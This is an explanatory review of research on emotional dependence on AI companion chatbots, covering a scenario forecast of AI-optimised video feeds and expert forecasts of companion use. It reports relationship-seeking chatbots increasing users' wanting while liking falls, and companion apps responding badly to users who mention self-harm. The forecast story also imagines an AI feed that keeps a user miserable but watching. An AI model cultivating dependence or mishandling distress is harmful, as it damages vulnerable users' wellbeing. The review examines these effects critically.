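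The trial's most worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, beyond a five-minute minimum. A participant whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer, without the chatbot causing the loneliness. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events like this.

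Use was also light. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent about 28. After the first week, average scores for dependence and problematic use were close to the lowest possible. People who had used companion apps before the trial ended it with higher scores on both, though they may have chosen those apps because they were already prone to such attachments.

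### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Is a warmer chatbot harder to give up? To find out, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the warmth of a language model directly. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, v, a list that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, and added it to the model's internal representation, h:

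h′ = h + λv

The number λ controlled how warm or cold the chatbot was. At +1 it was very warm, joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have personal experiences. At 0 the model was unchanged, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Users find it harder to override this kind of change than a written instruction to be friendly.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned them at random to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

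After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging.

Each week, participants also reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the researchers used as a measure of wanting. People with warm versions scored 6 points higher than people with cold ones, and their scores rose faster over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

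Liking therefore fell while wanting grew, which resembles what Robinson and Berridge describe in drug addiction. The resemblance is loose because feeling sad at the end of a conversation is much milder than craving a drug. Wanting also grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it. But a deepening friendship doesn't explain the results well either, because participants felt less understood as the month went on.

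The researchers also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their ratings over time showed them wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would fit this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The published odds ratio implies rates of roughly 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. Most of the people who fitted the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have fitted it with a cold one too, so 23% is a poor estimate of how many people a companion makes dependent.

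Combining a warm chatbot with emotional conversations had a larger effect. It raised the share of people who showed the pattern by about 9 percentage points compared with a cold chatbot and political conversations.

None of this made people measurably healthier or less lonely. The warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but that benefit faded over the month. At the end, the two groups had almost the same emotional health, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. People who had discussed emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who had discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation trial and the month-long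 trial, but the comparison suggests that emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm.

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored about 0.28 on the same scale, so ordinary chatbots were approaching the dose that produced the most attachment but had not reached it.

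This gives companies a reason to make chatbots somewhat warmer, but not as warm as possible. It also shows a problem with training on people's immediate reactions, since ratings from a first conversation would exaggerate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. Memory, another feature that could plausibly make people attached to a chatbot, made little difference to most outcomes in this trial.

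### Who seeks out a companion?

Most people in these trials hadn't chosen to have a companion. Surveys can reach people who have, but then it is again hard to tell cause from effect.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.ai. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Only 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The 237 participants who also donated their chat histories sought emotional or social support in 80% of their 4,664 sessions.

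People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships. But among users in general, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing. This may be partly because the measure of intensity counted emotional connection to the chatbot as well as time spent.

Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in wellbeing between companionship seekers and other users was wider among intense users. In their statistical model, other users' wellbeing rose by 0.30 with each step up in intensity. The slope for companionship seekers was 0.31 lower, or about zero, so their wellbeing did not fall with heavier use, but it did not rise either.

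The pattern was more troubling for self-disclosure, meaning willingness to share private thoughts and experiences. Companionship seekers who were more willing to confide in the chatbot reported lower wellbeing. The slope was 0.08 for other users and 0.38 lower, or about −0.30, for companionship seekers. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship seekers from their descriptions of the chatbot instead of their stated main reason for using it.

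Confiding in a chatbot might make people feel worse, but people who already feel bad also have more to confide. In the most personal conversations, 61% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. Someone with suicidal thoughts would have low wellbeing whether or not they told a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot establish cause. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) nonetheless states that people with few offline friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support". The survey measured loneliness only once, so it cannot show a change.

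In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, according to De Freitas. Thirty of the users, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their accounts can't prove that the app saved them, but they are a reason not to treat every strong attachment as harmful.

Following people over time should help separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* followed up Character.ai users after about a year. It found no significant direct link between how people used chatbots at the start and how they felt at follow-up, after controlling for their wellbeing at the start and their chatbot use at follow-up.

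The study did find an indirect link between chatbot use and later wellbeing. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and people who used them more a year later had lower wellbeing at that time. These heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained much of the link with wellbeing. But later use, time with others and later wellbeing were all measured in the same survey, so people who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to chatbots as a result. The indirect effects were also small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

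Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and at the start they had been less happy and had used the chatbots less intensely than those who didn't return. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as they could. About a quarter of those who returned (108) had stopped using the chatbots. Many users evidently can stop, though the survey doesn't show how hard it was or what happened to the participants who didn't return.

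In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the participants viewed the new chatbot differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week. Their views of their own companions also predicted how they saw the new chatbot.

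Existing users may therefore bring much of the relationship with them. If so, a company couldn't make everyone equally attached by copying a popular companion, but someone who had already bonded with one companion might bond with another fairly quickly. But Hwang and colleagues measured people's perceptions and did not test whether a new chatbot could replace a companion someone had lost.

Interviews also suggest that the same product affects people differently. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, argues that the chatbots intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) also found mixed effects. Social media posts showed more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more expression of grief and more focus on other people. In interviews,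 some users said their companions let them rehearse social situations, while others described relying on them too much. If companions mainly amplify existing differences, an average effect near zero could hide benefits to some people and harm to others.

### How many people rely on a chatbot emotionally?

Estimates of emotional attachment to AI depend heavily on whether researchers count a company's users, the users of a companion app, or the members of an online forum. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The company searched for these signs in conversations, so it could miss people who rely on ChatGPT without saying so. A week is also too short to show whether the attachment lasts.

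The share is probably much higher on apps built for companionship. In a study De Freitas describes, Replika users on average rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below every kind of human relationship they were asked about, including strangers. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet.

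Forums for companion users contain the most dramatic accounts. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used software to find 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion. The study grouped the companions by role, such as romantic partner, coach or guardian, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction in what people wrote.

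The signs varied with the role the companion played. When it played a romantic partner, the most notable signs were using it to change one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common when it played a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). This fits the ChatGPT trial's finding that practical conversations can also be associated with dependence.

These percentages describe posts that people chose to write, so they don't measure how common addiction is among users. People whose use is brief and causes no problems have little to post about. For r/CharacterAI, the largest community, the researchers used only posts that were popular with other members, which may favour striking stories.

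### The dispute over the word "addiction"

A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the 12 studies it examined did not establish either true attachment to chatbots or a distinct addiction. The case for attachment is stronger than the case for addiction.

De Freitas argues that bonds with companions meet the four usual tests of attachment: people seek closeness to the companion, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to go out and do other things. He cites Replika users who kept the app open while they worked, and users who grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. He concedes that the evidence for the fourth test is the most tentative. Much of the other evidence is people's descriptions of their own feelings, and someone can describe love or grief for a chatbot without being attached to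 it as a child is to a parent.

De Freitas also thinks that guilt about abandoning a companion that seems to need care can keep people using it, in addition to the comfort it gives them. If so, he predicts that people who feel responsible for their companion will withdraw more from other people than users who get the same comfort but don't feel responsible. Nobody has yet reported a test of this prediction.

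Arguments that companion use is addictive usually start from psychologist Mark Griffiths's six signs of addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, requires increasing amounts for the same effect, causes distress when it stops, creates conflict, and draws the person back after attempts to quit. Agarwal and colleagues adapted this list for their analysis of Reddit. Hwang and colleagues included three of the signs among their measures of attachment to companions.

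Some of these signs are too easy to meet when applied to chatbots. Almost anyone who talks to a companion for comfort uses it to change their mood, as they might use music or a call to their mother. Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the sign about needing growing amounts with "attachment to chatbot", which assumes that attachment is a sign of addiction. The Spanish study of adolescents and social media gives another reason for caution, because wanting more and more social media was not associated with feeling worse.

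Failed attempts to stop, and harm that continues because of them, would be better evidence. Some Reddit users describe both, but nobody in these studies received a diagnosis, and none of the trials lasted close to the 12 months that WHO normally requires for a diagnosis of gaming disorder. The results of the word-game trial and the number of Character.ai users who stopped are also evidence against a strong pull on most people.

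Some people seem to use companions problematically, but nobody has yet shown that chatbots cause a distinct disorder. Some of these people may have another problem, such as depression, that makes them withdraw and talk to a chatbot instead. To tell the difference, clinicians could interview heavy users several times over a year and check whether these users lost control of their chatbot use before or after their other problems began.

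### Average users, heavy users and minors

Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a month seems to have little effect on the average adult's wellbeing. The trial by Kirk and colleagues was large enough that a warm chatbot is unlikely to have changed emotional health by more than about 0.05 standard deviations compared with a cold one. That limit is slightly smaller than the gain from leaving Facebook for six weeks. Companions do relieve loneliness in the short term, but the evidence that the relief lasts is mixed. The trial with college students suggests that a companion designed to support wellbeing may do better than one designed to keep people talking.

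Heavy users report more loneliness, more dependence and less time with other people, but researchers haven't shown how much of this the chatbots cause. The trials included hardly any of these users. Even the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial spent less than half an hour a day with it, while Chai Research says the average session on its app lasts 90 minutes. Researchers could recruit heavy users who want to cut down, pay a random half of them to do so, and compare the two groups after several months. The paid group would need to cut down gradually and with support, because some people reacted badly to losing GPT-4o.

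The evidence about minors is the weakest, because every trial that reported ages enrolled adults. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, asked 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. According to De Freitas, a third had chosen a companion over a person for an important or serious conversation, and 31% found such conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. But 18% used companions to practise social interactions, which might help a shy teenager talk to people.

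Companion use may have larger effects on teenagers. De Freitas points out that their sensitivity to social rewards develops before their impulse control, and audits have found that companion apps often respond badly to users who mention depression or self-harm. Families have also sued over the deaths of young users. These cases show that the stakes can be very high, but not how often companions harm or help teenagers.

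## What does a scenario of the future feed predict, and how much of it has happened?

Experiments can test only feeds and companions that already exist. To think about later ones, some people write scenario forecasts, which are concrete stories of how events might unfold, written to expose their assumptions. The writer has to decide who builds what, in what order, and how people react, so readers can check each step later. A prediction that feeds will "become more addictive" is harder to check, because whoever made it can nearly always claim to have been right.

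One scenario of the future feed is *GTFO of the Social Internet Before you Can't*, a short story about an office worker named Miro and his colleague Yindi. (GTFO is a crude way of saying "get out".) A writer called keltan posted it on May 4, 2025 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He had spent a few days trying to set out his reasoning as an argument, but found it too complex and wrote a story instead. He added a short defence of the forecast and answered readers' comments.

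### The story of Miro and Yindi

Yindi sends Miro a link to a video on NetMe, a fictional video platform. It shows a shortcut in Mario Kart, which he manages on his eighth try, and he proudly tells her. By spring he spends four hours a day on NetMe, though he would be embarrassed to list it as an interest. A few AI-generated videos appear in his feed, but he can usually spot them and skips them.

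The forecast then has six main steps:

1. NetMe commissions an AI from OpenBrain, an invented company. The AI rewrites the ranking code many times an hour, using data on what people do and how they answer surveys, and keeps the changes that work.
2. Miro and the rest of the world come to spend about 8.5 hours a day on NetMe. When social scientists publish a paper on the rise, their figures are already out of date.
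3. Generated videos fill the feed. People all over the world make them because they attract views, and Miro stops noticing which ones are fake.
4. NetMe replaces its feed of followed accounts with a chat feature. Viewers swipe on a video, and an AI plays whoever appears in it. The company advertises this as a way to question the physicist Richard Feynman about his lectures, but Miro mostly talks to an animated character he names Yindee.
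5. The feed stays mediocre. The system has learned that people with a perfect feed log out and never come back, so it mostly shows videos that are just interesting enough.
6. Miro stays although he is miserable. Sometimes he sees a video urging him to delete NetMe, and the videos after it are always excellent, which rewards him for staying.

Meanwhile Yindi, who makes art for their company, loses her job. She meets Miro for a drink, planning to ask if she can stay with him for a few days, but he keeps checking the time.

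According to keltan, none of this requires human-level AI, and it could happen within two years, by May 2027. He stresses that Miro does not enjoy NetMe, unlike the people in stories about machines that deliver endless pleasure. Robinson and Berridge describe the same gap between wanting and liking in drug addiction, but keltan noticed it by watching friends scroll through videos he would never have expected them to choose.

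### What readers disputed

One reader thought the story was milder than its title implied. Miro is irritated, watches videos all day and loses touch with a few people, but he does not die, go mad or become anybody's servant. The reader added that many people in farming and industrial societies have had lives at least as bad. keltan agreed that much of history was worse, but said he would still welcome even a 1% cut in the number of people who limp through life. That is a fair reason to care about the forecast, but he also concedes that he is predicting chronic discontent, which is much milder than captivity.

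The same reader compared the social internet to a city, which has its own dangers but also offers work, old friends and news on obscure subjects. Here keltan agreed almost entirely. He thinks social media was good for the world up to a point, and credits it with making young people more accepting of gay classmates. But he would leave a city if living there meant being alone, disliking his job and neglecting his body, even if the food delivery was good. The two disagree mainly about how many people will end up in that position, which a story about one man can't show.

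Other readers objected that people can refuse the feed. One stopped reading halfway through the first part of the story because Miro seemed to him like a zombie from the start. Another reads every site in chronological order, and a third had installed software that blocks YouTube. keltan's title tells people to leave, so he accepts that they can do so now, but he claims that leaving will get harder. He has begun downloading whole YouTube channels so that he can watch them away from the site.

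People who install blocking software are probably unusual, but many people want more control over their use. When Allcott and colleagues offered people optional limits on their apps, most used them. The limits cut use by about half as much as the researchers estimated perfect self-control would. Refusing the feed therefore partly works, at least with a convenient tool and with feeds as they were in 2020.

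A more hopeful critic suggested that companies might profit from AI that improves its users' lives. keltan thought this possible but unlikely, because the same market had produced today's platforms. He found it easier to imagine bots selling subscriptions to pornography or Snapchat. When OpenAI closed its video app Sora, one reader praised the company for not making the app more addictive. Another gave it almost no credit because he thought OpenAI wanted the computing power for language models. Press reports about the closure mostly support his explanation.

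### Scoring the steps

Five months of keltan's two years remain, so a step that has not happened by December 2026 could still happen in time.

| Step | Record to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI rewrites the ranking code many times an hour | AI agents at Google propose changes to YouTube's ranking every day, and engineers review the final results | Partly happened |
| Average use reaches 8.5 hours a day | The average was about 2.4 hours in 2024, and later growth has been far too slow | Not happened |
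| Generated videos fill the feed | Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of generated videos, and OpenAI closed its own | Partly happened |
| Viewers chat with personas from the videos | Instagram offers AI characters to talk to | Partly happened |
| The feed stays mediocre because satisfied users leave | No published test shows this effect | Not happened, on present evidence |
| People stay without enjoying it | Some users do, and did before 2025 | Happened, but not new |

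The first step came closest to describing a new development. Google's agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week. At six rewrites an hour, NetMe's AI would make about 1,000 changes a week, a number some company may well reach soon. Knowing which changes to keep is harder. A test that can detect a 0.1% change in use needs about 16 million people in each of two groups, so a platform with 400 million daily users could run only about twelve such tests at once, unless it put the same people in more than one.

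Larger improvements are much easier to detect. A 5% gain would show up with about 6,400 people in each group, and a big platform gets that many users within seconds. An AI could therefore rewrite a poor ranking system every few minutes and quickly learn what works. A mature feed has few 5% gains left, and the launches by Google's agents moved YouTube's site-wide metrics by less than 0.1%. In September 2026 keltan added a note that models that are better at mathematics might improve ranking algorithms, and that such models now exist. These models may well produce better ideas, but the platform still has to test them on the same number of people.

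Sora was a partial test of the third step. When OpenAI launched it, the company said it was worried about doomscrolling and addiction (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*). Most of Sora's users left before it closed. keltan had argued that AI would not need artistic taste to fill a feed, because a platform could test masses of poor videos and keep the few that worked. Sora's decline suggests that this is harder than it sounds, or at least that OpenAI could not do it within a few months.

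But in the story, Miro sees generated videos in his ordinary feed, where other people post them, rather than in a separate app, so their share of views on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram would be a better test. Generated videos could also reduce the time people spend on social media. Michigan Public (2025) reported that trust and safety professionals, who work to keep platforms free of abuse, expected Sora to make deepfakes normal, and that this might lead people to disengage.

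Meta released its AI characters to the public in July 2024, ten months before the story, so people could already talk to a chatbot on a social network. The new part was combining chatbots with the video feed, so that every video leads to a conversation. keltan says he wrote this before hearing Mark Zuckerberg describe a similar vision in a podcast interview. The match makes this a good guess about what a company would want to build, but it is weaker evidence about whether viewers would use it.

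The claim that satisfied users leave for good has the least support. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, better videos lengthen sessions, and nobody quits because a visit was too good. In Kuaishou's live tests, people also spent more time in the app when its recommendations improved. The model does produce something like a feed that is barely good enough, because a platform that can change only how much its videos make people want another gets the longest sessions when users gain nothing overall from a visit.

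A weaker version of keltan's idea may still be right. Perhaps an occasional excellent video among dull ones keeps people watching longer than steady quality does, as occasional wins keep gamblers at a slot machine. A platform could test this by showing two groups the same videos, with the best ones spaced evenly for one group and unpredictably for the other, then comparing retention over several months.

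The last step already happens. Nearly half of young Americans in one poll wished that TikTok had never existed, and many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied kept using it although they would have paid to have it removed from their campus. In Noema's *The Last Days of Social Media* (2025), James O'Sullivan, an academic who studies technology and culture, calls scrolling half-compulsive and compares it to scratching an itch. Belshaw quotes the passage in *A design philosophy that treats users as citizens*. O'Sullivan notes that in the mid-2010s about two-thirds of American adults considered what they read on social media mostly reliable. The share is now under half, and young people keep scrolling even though their trust has fallen the most.

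None of this shows that these people have lost control. The students stayed mostly because their friends did, and viewers can enjoy a video of a dog without trusting it.

### Could average use reach 8.5 hours a day?

The story's most testable prediction is its figure of 8.5 hours a day. Samarin's *How to Quit Social Media in 5 Easy Steps* cites a 2024 report by the market research company GWI that put the average user's time on social media at about 143 minutes a day. That average would have to grow by a factor of about 3.6 to reach 8.5 hours (510 minutes), or by 89% a year to get there in two years.

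Average time on social media had been falling, not rising, before the story appeared. In October 2025 the Financial Times published an analysis of GWI's surveys, which cover about 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. It found that time on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024. The fall was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, but use was still rising in North America.

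A peak has several possible explanations. People may have run out of time they were willing to give up, or habits formed during the pandemic may have faded. Some may have moved to private messages or chatbots, in which case they might spend as long on their phones as before. GWI also relies on what people report, and many people misjudge how long they scroll.

These surveys end before Sora, Vibes and most of the automated work on ranking, so they can't show what those did. Meta's figures are more recent. Time on Instagram grew by at least 10% in the year to mid-2026, which is a healthy rate for a business but nowhere near what the story needs. If the average person's use had tripled since 2024, Instagram would very probably have grown much faster than that. At a steady 10% a year, getting from 143 minutes to 510 would take

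ln(510/143) / ln(1.10) ≈ 13 years.

Even that overstates how much of the forecast has happened, because Instagram's total includes time from new users and time people used to spend on rival apps.

Growth would also have to slow as usage approached the limit of waking hours. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week. At 8.5 hours a day, NetMe would take 59.5 of them. A full-time job takes about 40 more, which leaves about 12.5 hours a week, or less than two hours a day, for cooking, travel, washing, children and friends.

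keltan gets around this by having Miro do two things at once. He watches while he eats and as he falls asleep, and he sticks his phone to the shower door. A platform could record very long hours this way, but a minute of video playing behind the shampoo is worth less to an advertiser than a minute of attention. It is also weaker evidence of addiction, much as a radio that plays all day in a kitchen doesn't show that the cook is hooked on it.

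For one person, 8.5 hours a day is much more believable. American teenagers already average about three and a half hours a day on YouTube and TikTok together, close to Miro's starting point, and some must spend far longer. The number of very heavy users could grow without changing the overall average much. Suppose 5% of users rose to Miro's 510 minutes a day while everyone else stayed at an average of 143. The overall average would rise to only about 161 minutes. If the other 95% also cut their use by 20 minutes, it would fall slightly below 143.

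A peak in average use is therefore good evidence that the whole world won't be on NetMe for 8.5 hours a day, but weak evidence about how many people will lose control. To measure how many do, researchers would need the full distribution of hours and would have to ask the heaviest users whether they had tried to stop. keltan thinks Miro's fate is likely for a large percentage of people who work and pay their own rent, but he doesn't give the percentage.

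### How much can a story tell us about the future?

Each step of Miro's story sounds plausible after the one before, which can make the whole seem likelier than it is. Suppose that each of the six steps has an 80% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that all six happen is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The steps are not independent, though. If AI turns out to be very good at holding attention, several of them become more likely together. Imagine an even chance that it does, with each step then 95% likely, and 65% likely otherwise. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all six rises to

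0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If generated videos put people off, the third step would instead make the second less likely, and the chance of the full story could drop below 26%. These figures show why a forecaster has to consider how the steps affect each other as well as how likely each one is. They are not estimates for the Miro story, whose second step should be given a probability much lower than 80%.

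People are bad at this, including professional forecasters. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break diplomatic relations, and another how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion gave the break a cause, which made it easier to imagine. The detail of Miro's phone on the shower door probably makes his scenario seem more likely to readers in a similar way.

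The opposite mistake is to dismiss a scenario because one detail was wrong. People could lose control of their feeds without chatting to a character from a video, or while watching only videos made by humans. Feeds are at least as likely to become much more addictive by some route as by keltan's route in particular.

Other writers have started from the same premise of cheap, unlimited content and reached different conclusions. Belshaw's *Lessin's five steps and the coming AI apocalypse* discusses an earlier essay by the technology journalist Charles Arthur, which warns of people too absorbed by generated content to read a book, with perhaps just enough to annoy them when their attention flags. This resembles Miro's feed. According to Belshaw's *Logging off from AI?*, the game developer Lars Doucet expected AI spam to drive people away instead. If anyone can create a thousand accounts that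 chat convincingly about knitting or trout fishing, people may give up on open networks and retreat to smaller places.

O'Sullivan, too, thinks the big platforms are failing under the flood of AI content, but World of Weird Things' *the prophets of social media's demise* (2025) replies that he may be declaring their end too early. All of these endings are easy to imagine, so choosing between them requires evidence, such as the fall in average use or the number of people who left Sora. So far that evidence fits the retreat somewhat better than the capture, but it doesn't fit either very well, since Instagram is still growing.

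A writer can also build the dependence between steps into the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, did this in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given while writing 2023, and continued to 2026. In symbols, he was judging

P(all) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

instead of treating each event separately. The product still shrinks as the story gets longer, so he did not expect every detail to come true. But the dates make his errors easy to find. He had AI matching human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, for example, and Meta built a system in 2022 that finished in the top 10% of players in an online league. In that case he was too slow. keltan's OpenBrain shares its name with the company in *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write and that appeared a month before Miro's story.

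Pataranutaporn and Mahari's essay on "addictive intelligence" describes a mechanism without giving a dated sequence of events. In this mechanism, a companion that always gives and never asks for anything leaves people less able to deal with each other. Leaving out dates avoids false precision, but it also means that nobody can say in a given year whether the essay was right.

*Being Human in 2035* (2025), from Elon University in North Carolina, collects essays by nearly 200 technology experts on how AI may change people within a decade. Some expect people to hand over their thinking and relationships to machines, while others expect them to become more curious and creative. Reading many short forecasts helps readers avoid giving too much weight to one vivid story. But most of the essays are less specific than keltan's, and few could be scored step by step as his can.

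His forecast would be even easier to score if it included a few numbers. For instance, he could have given a 30% chance that by May 2027 at least 5% of American adults would spend eight hours a day on video feeds and would have tried and failed to cut down. A tracking study could check whether this happened, and a reader who thought 30% was too high could offer a different figure.

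## How many people are expected to use AI companions, and can the estimates be trusted?

keltan gave no probabilities for Miro's future, but several hundred specialists have put numbers on a related question: how many American adults will use AI for companionship every day. They belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how the panel works and report its first three surveys.

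### How the panel works

The panel's 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public. Roughly once a month, everyone gets five or six questions, each with some background data and usually a rule for how the answer will be decided. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, explains each forecast in writing, and earns $2,000 for a full year.

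When the answer is a quantity, forecasters give three numbers. Someone who answers 10%, 15% and 25% sees a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 10%, an even chance that it will be below 15%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 25%. The institute ties rewards to scoring rules that make honesty the best policy. A standard rule for such forecasts charges a penalty like this:

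penalty = t × (outcome − forecast), if the outcome is higher than the forecast

penalty = (1 − t) × (forecast − outcome), if the outcome is lower

For the highest of the three numbers, t is 0.75, so the penalty is 0.75 for each point the forecast is too low and 0.25 for each point it is too high. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by naming the number they think the outcome has a three-in-four chance of staying below. Naming a huge number to be safe would increase that penalty. This incentive is much weaker for distant dates, since nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until then.

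The experts may not be typical of their fields. The institute drew up lists of about 4,000 people, and only about 280 of them took part, along with others who joined by recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Adjusting for this overrepresentation barely changed the results.

None of the panel's four categories covers psychologists or clinicians, which is a bigger problem for forecasting companionship. The panel's members know a great deal about AI, but many may know no more about loneliness than anyone else.

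### The companion question

In the third survey, the institute asked forecasters what share of US adults would "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by 1 January 2028, 2031 and 2041, which it refers to as forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040. It told them that the share was 6% in July 2025, according to a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

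The answers will come from nationally representative polls that credible organisations carry out in the 12 months before each date. A person counts if they report using AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. If no suitable poll exists, the institute will run its own survey of at least 1,000 adults.

| Forecast for | Median expert | Middle half of the experts | A typical expert's own middle range |
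|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 10.9% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |

The third column shows how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave a best guess below the range, and a quarter gave one above it. For 2040, a tenth gave a best guess above 60%. The last column shows how unsure a typical expert is, with only a 50% chance that the true figure will fall inside the range. Superforecasters made similar forecasts to the experts, but the median member of the public expected only 20% by 2040.

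The expert medians rise in nearly a straight line, by about 1.6 percentage points a year until 2028, 1.7 until 2031 and 1.5 after that. New products more often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of willing customers. The straight line may come from combining the forecasts of experts who expect the fast stretch at different times, so it isn't good evidence that they expect steady growth.

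### Why the forecasters disagree

Forecasters who expect high use point to loneliness, which by some estimates affects about half of American adults. They also expect companions to become better at understanding people and to appear in cars, glasses and kitchens, so that someone could chat to one many times a day without seeking it out. Several noted that 25% of adults under 30 had already tried AI for companionship, and thought these users would keep the habit as they aged.

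One forecaster used Facebook as a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes help to estimate a new one. About half of American adults used Facebook daily in 2021, so the forecaster thought companions might spread as widely. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Facebook became more useful to each person as their friends joined, and some people stayed only because everyone else was there. A companion doesn't become more useful when other people have one. But unlike Facebook, it is useful even to its first user.

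Another forecaster, who expected low use, wrote that about a quarter of adults go to therapy, so companion use might level off around there. The figure probably comes from a survey in which about 23% of adults had received counselling or medication for their mental health in the past year, which is a wider group than those who go to therapy. Therapy also costs money and rarely happens every day. The two comparisons suggest ceilings of about 50% and 25%, and the median forecast for 2040 lies between them, much closer to 25%.

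Those who expect low use also think most people will find a chatbot's company unsatisfying, or see relying on it as a kind of failure. They expect older adults to resist using chatbots and the novelty to wear off. Some predict that suicides linked to chatbots will reduce trust and lead to tighter rules, while many who expect high use consider regulation unlikely.

The evidence on stigma is mixed. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that young adults were more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. Yet in a June 2026 survey on AI and health, 49% of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center (2026) that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness. Many young people evidently use chatbots for support despite this disapproval, but some may not admit it to a pollster. Since the forecast is about what people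 report, stigma could lower the result even if it didn't change what they do.

### How the wording changes the count

Surveys in 2026 put the share of Americans who have used AI companions between 4% and 35%. Most of that gap comes from differences in the questions pollsters asked.

The 6% baseline comes from a poll of 1,437 adults. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports that 16% had ever used AI for companionship. The poll's overall margin of error is 3.6 points, but the margin is smaller for shares near zero, about 1.7 points at 6%. A later poll with the same wording could therefore distinguish 10% from 6% fairly easily.

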